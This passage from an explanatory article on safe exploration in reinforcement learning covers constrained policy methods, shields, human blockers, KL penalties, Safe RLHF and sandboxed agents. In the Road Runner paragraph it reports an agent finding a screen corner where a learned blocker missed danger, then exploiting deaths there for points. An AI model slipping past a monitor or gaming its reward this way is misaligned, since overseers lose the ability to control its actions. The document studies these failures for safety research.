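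They also measured learning speed at the easiest level by dividing the average reward over all of training by the best final reward of any constrained method. P3O scored 0.59, compared with 0.51 and 0.48 for two Lagrangian methods. P3O also broke the limit most during training on seven of the eight tasks. The speed scores only compare constrained methods with one another, so they don't show how much slower these methods are than a learner with no limit.

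In the final scores, a constraint seems to help in one case and block learning in another. The table gives rewards, with costs in brackets. The cost limit was again 25.

| Task | PPO, no limit | PPO, Lagrangian | P3O | PPOSauté |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals, hardest level | 25.7 (193) | 7.0 (19) | 56.0 (24) | 52.7 (191) |
| Walk with two of six feet raised | 16.8 (60) | 15.5 (10) | 16.6 (12) | 11.7 (50) |
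| Walk with four of six feet raised | 15.6 (136) | 0.0 (1) | 0.1 (1) | 17.0 (107) |

On the hardest goal task, P3O got more than twice as much reward as PPO and stayed within the safety limit. PPO's low reward may have little to do with its failure to avoid hazards, though. PPOSauté, which gives the policy its remaining safety budget, got almost as much reward as P3O while breaking the limit as badly as PPO. Training settings also affect reward. On a box-pushing task, allowing only smaller changes in each update raised the rewards of three constrained methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81.

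In the walking task, keeping two feet off the ground barely reduced P3O's performance, but with four feet raised the agent hardly moved. Tomilin and colleagues' results don't show whether P3O failed to discover a safe gait or no good one exists.

Training without a safety limit and adding one halfway through helped a two-legged robot on a path with hazards, where training with the limit from the start had made it too cautious. On a reaching task, all but one of the methods still broke the limit at the end of training. This approach only makes sense in a simulator, since the first half of training has no safety limit.

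### Stopping an action before it happens

A different approach is to check each action before the agent takes it. A formal shield does this with rules or a model of the environment that engineers supply. It identifies states from which harm could be unavoidable and blocks every action that might lead to one. This guarantees that the agent stays out of those states, as long as the model is right.

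A shield can speed up learning by removing useless choices. If it blocks the wrong turn at 5 of the maze's 20 junctions, a robot that chooses at random at the other 15 needs about 33,000 episodes on average to reach the charger, instead of about a million. But if the shield blocks the correct turn at even one junction, the robot can never reach the charger.

A learned recovery policy needs less prior knowledge. A network estimates how likely an action is to lead to harm, and if the risk is too high, the recovery policy, which is trained to return the agent to safety, takes over. The network has to learn from examples of danger, which may come from old records or a simulator, and its estimates can be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

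The third option is to have a human watch and intervene. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch agents play slowed-down Atari games for about four and a half hours and block certain "catastrophic" moves. In Pong, for example, the person stopped the agent from moving its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. A network trained on the person's decisions then took over the blocking.

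The agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold but not to zero. An earlier version of the blocker failed after 16 million frames, when the agent found a corner of the screen where the blocker didn't detect the danger. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay an easy level for more points, so finding such a place could raise its score.

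In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, agents that were blocked from taking forbidden actions seemed to learn faster than agents that were only penalised for them, and they earned much more reward. In Pong, a penalised agent kept forgetting that the forbidden area was bad and had to enter it again to relearn this. So blocking an action can be better for learning than punishing it, although Saunders and colleagues didn't report how fast agents learned without blocking or penalties.

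### What human oversight costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of catastrophes for the blocker took about four and a half hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and one attempted catastrophe per 166 observations. After the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted only about one per 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days without a break, or about 11 months at eight hours a day. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge, and the estimated time is at least a year.

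A more sample-efficient agent can take longer to supervise because it soon stops trying actions that should be blocked, and so stops providing examples of them. Saunders and colleagues suggest letting the human supervisor rest while the agent is in familiar, safe areas.

With real robots, interventions can also help with sparse rewards. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes systems in which a person takes over when exploration becomes unsafe or unproductive, and the robot then learns from the corrections. The paper's own method trains a second agent to decide when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control, with a person as backup.

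### Starting from a safe policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* tested its method on a real remote-controlled race car. The method falls back on a known safe policy. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. It started with a cautious policy from a physics simulator and then learned on the real track. Across five repetitions, it reached about twice the starting policy's reward and kept to the safety limit throughout training.

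The car's policy was also trained in a learned model, where each run ended as soon as the safe policy would have had to take over. This encouraged it to look for good routes that didn't require a takeover. The experiment compared the car with its starting policy rather than with an unconstrained learner, so we don't know how much, if at all, the limit slowed learning.

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot's policy entirely inside a model that predicts video of what the robot will see, using a constrained version of GRPO that scores success and harm separately. This avoids damage in the real world during training, but the policy can learn only from what the video model predicts.

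Safety can also save hours on a real robot even when it requires more episodes. Suppose each of the delivery robot's trips takes a minute and repairing it after a fall takes half an hour. An unconstrained robot needs an average of 2.5 minutes per attempt at the shortcut, including repairs. A constrained robot that takes the shortcut in one of every five episodes needs 6.5 minutes. It is five times slower in episodes but only 2.6 times slower in hours. If a repair takes ten hours, the constrained robot is only 13% slower in hours.

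### How much a KL penalty slows learning

The KL penalty in language model training limits how far a model moves from a reference model. It doesn't measure harm, so it works as a safety constraint only to the extent that the reference model is safe.

Its effect on speed is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, the starting pass rate is p₀, and training only shifts probability between correct and incorrect answers. At pass rate p, the penalty multiplies the policy gradient's push towards correct answers by

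1 − β · [log(p/(1 − p)) − log(p₀/(1 − p₀))]

The push weakens as the pass rate rises, and progress stops when the expression reaches zero. The table starts from a pass rate of 0.1%.

| β | Weaker push at a 50% pass rate | Highest pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.7% | almost 100% |
| 0.04 | 28% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 96% |
| 0.2 | never gets there | 13% |

DeepSeek published penalty values of 0.04 and later 0.001, so by this calculation the penalty slowed learning somewhat at first and then hardly at all. The real effect may be larger, because a model that learns to reason at length also changes the style and structure of its output, and the penalty applies to those changes too.

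In return, the penalty makes it harder for a few bad updates to pull the model far off course. Many recipes for reasoning models leave it out so the model can move further, which also avoids running the reference model on every rollout. *DAPO* dropped the penalty alongside several other changes, so its overall improvement doesn't show how much speed came from dropping the penalty.

### Constraints on harmful answers

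Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, has people compare pairs of answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. The first set of comparisons trains a reward model, and the second trains a cost model, which scores harm. A Lagrangian method then trains the language model to be more helpful while keeping its average harm score below a limit, adjusting the weight given to harm along the way. Some later methods calculate this weight first, which avoids adjusting it and the language model at the same time.

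This is a constraint on the finished model more than a form of safe exploration. During training, harmful answers go to a scoring model rather than a user, so the learner can produce them and learn from the results. The constraint may still make the finished model less helpful.

### Sandboxes, permissions and approvals

An agent with access to real systems can do harm during training. Developers can run it in an isolated copy of a website or code repository, limit its permissions, or require a person's approval for certain actions. The same safeguards may slow down users of a released product, but they affect learning only if the developer also trains the model with them in place.

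Human approval of every action is impossible at current scales. If each rollout in a training run of 100 million, like Beam's, contained 200 actions, one person would need about 500 years to check them all at the Pong experiment's rate of 0.8 seconds per decision. Asking for approval only before rare, risky actions is more practical but still causes delays. If 5% of rollouts include such an action, 56% of groups of 16 rollouts contain at least one, and GRPO can't compare the whole group until someone has answered.

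Isolation may well speed up training, because a developer can run many copies of an environment at once and restore each one after a mistake. But the copies are less realistic. A copied online shop has no real customers, so an agent may learn habits that fail on the live site. Permissions, like a shield, can either speed up or slow learning. Removing irrelevant tools leaves the agent with fewer useless actions to try, but if a task requires installing software and the agent isn't allowed to, every rollout fails and GRPO provides no learning signal.

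These claims rest on arguments and arithmetic, not measurements. To measure the effects, a developer would have to train the same model on the same tasks with and without each restriction, then compare successes per rollout, training time and performance on real systems. The robot and game experiments are a poor substitute, because most of their agents had to discover the dangers by trial and error, while a language model's pretraining text already describes many of them.
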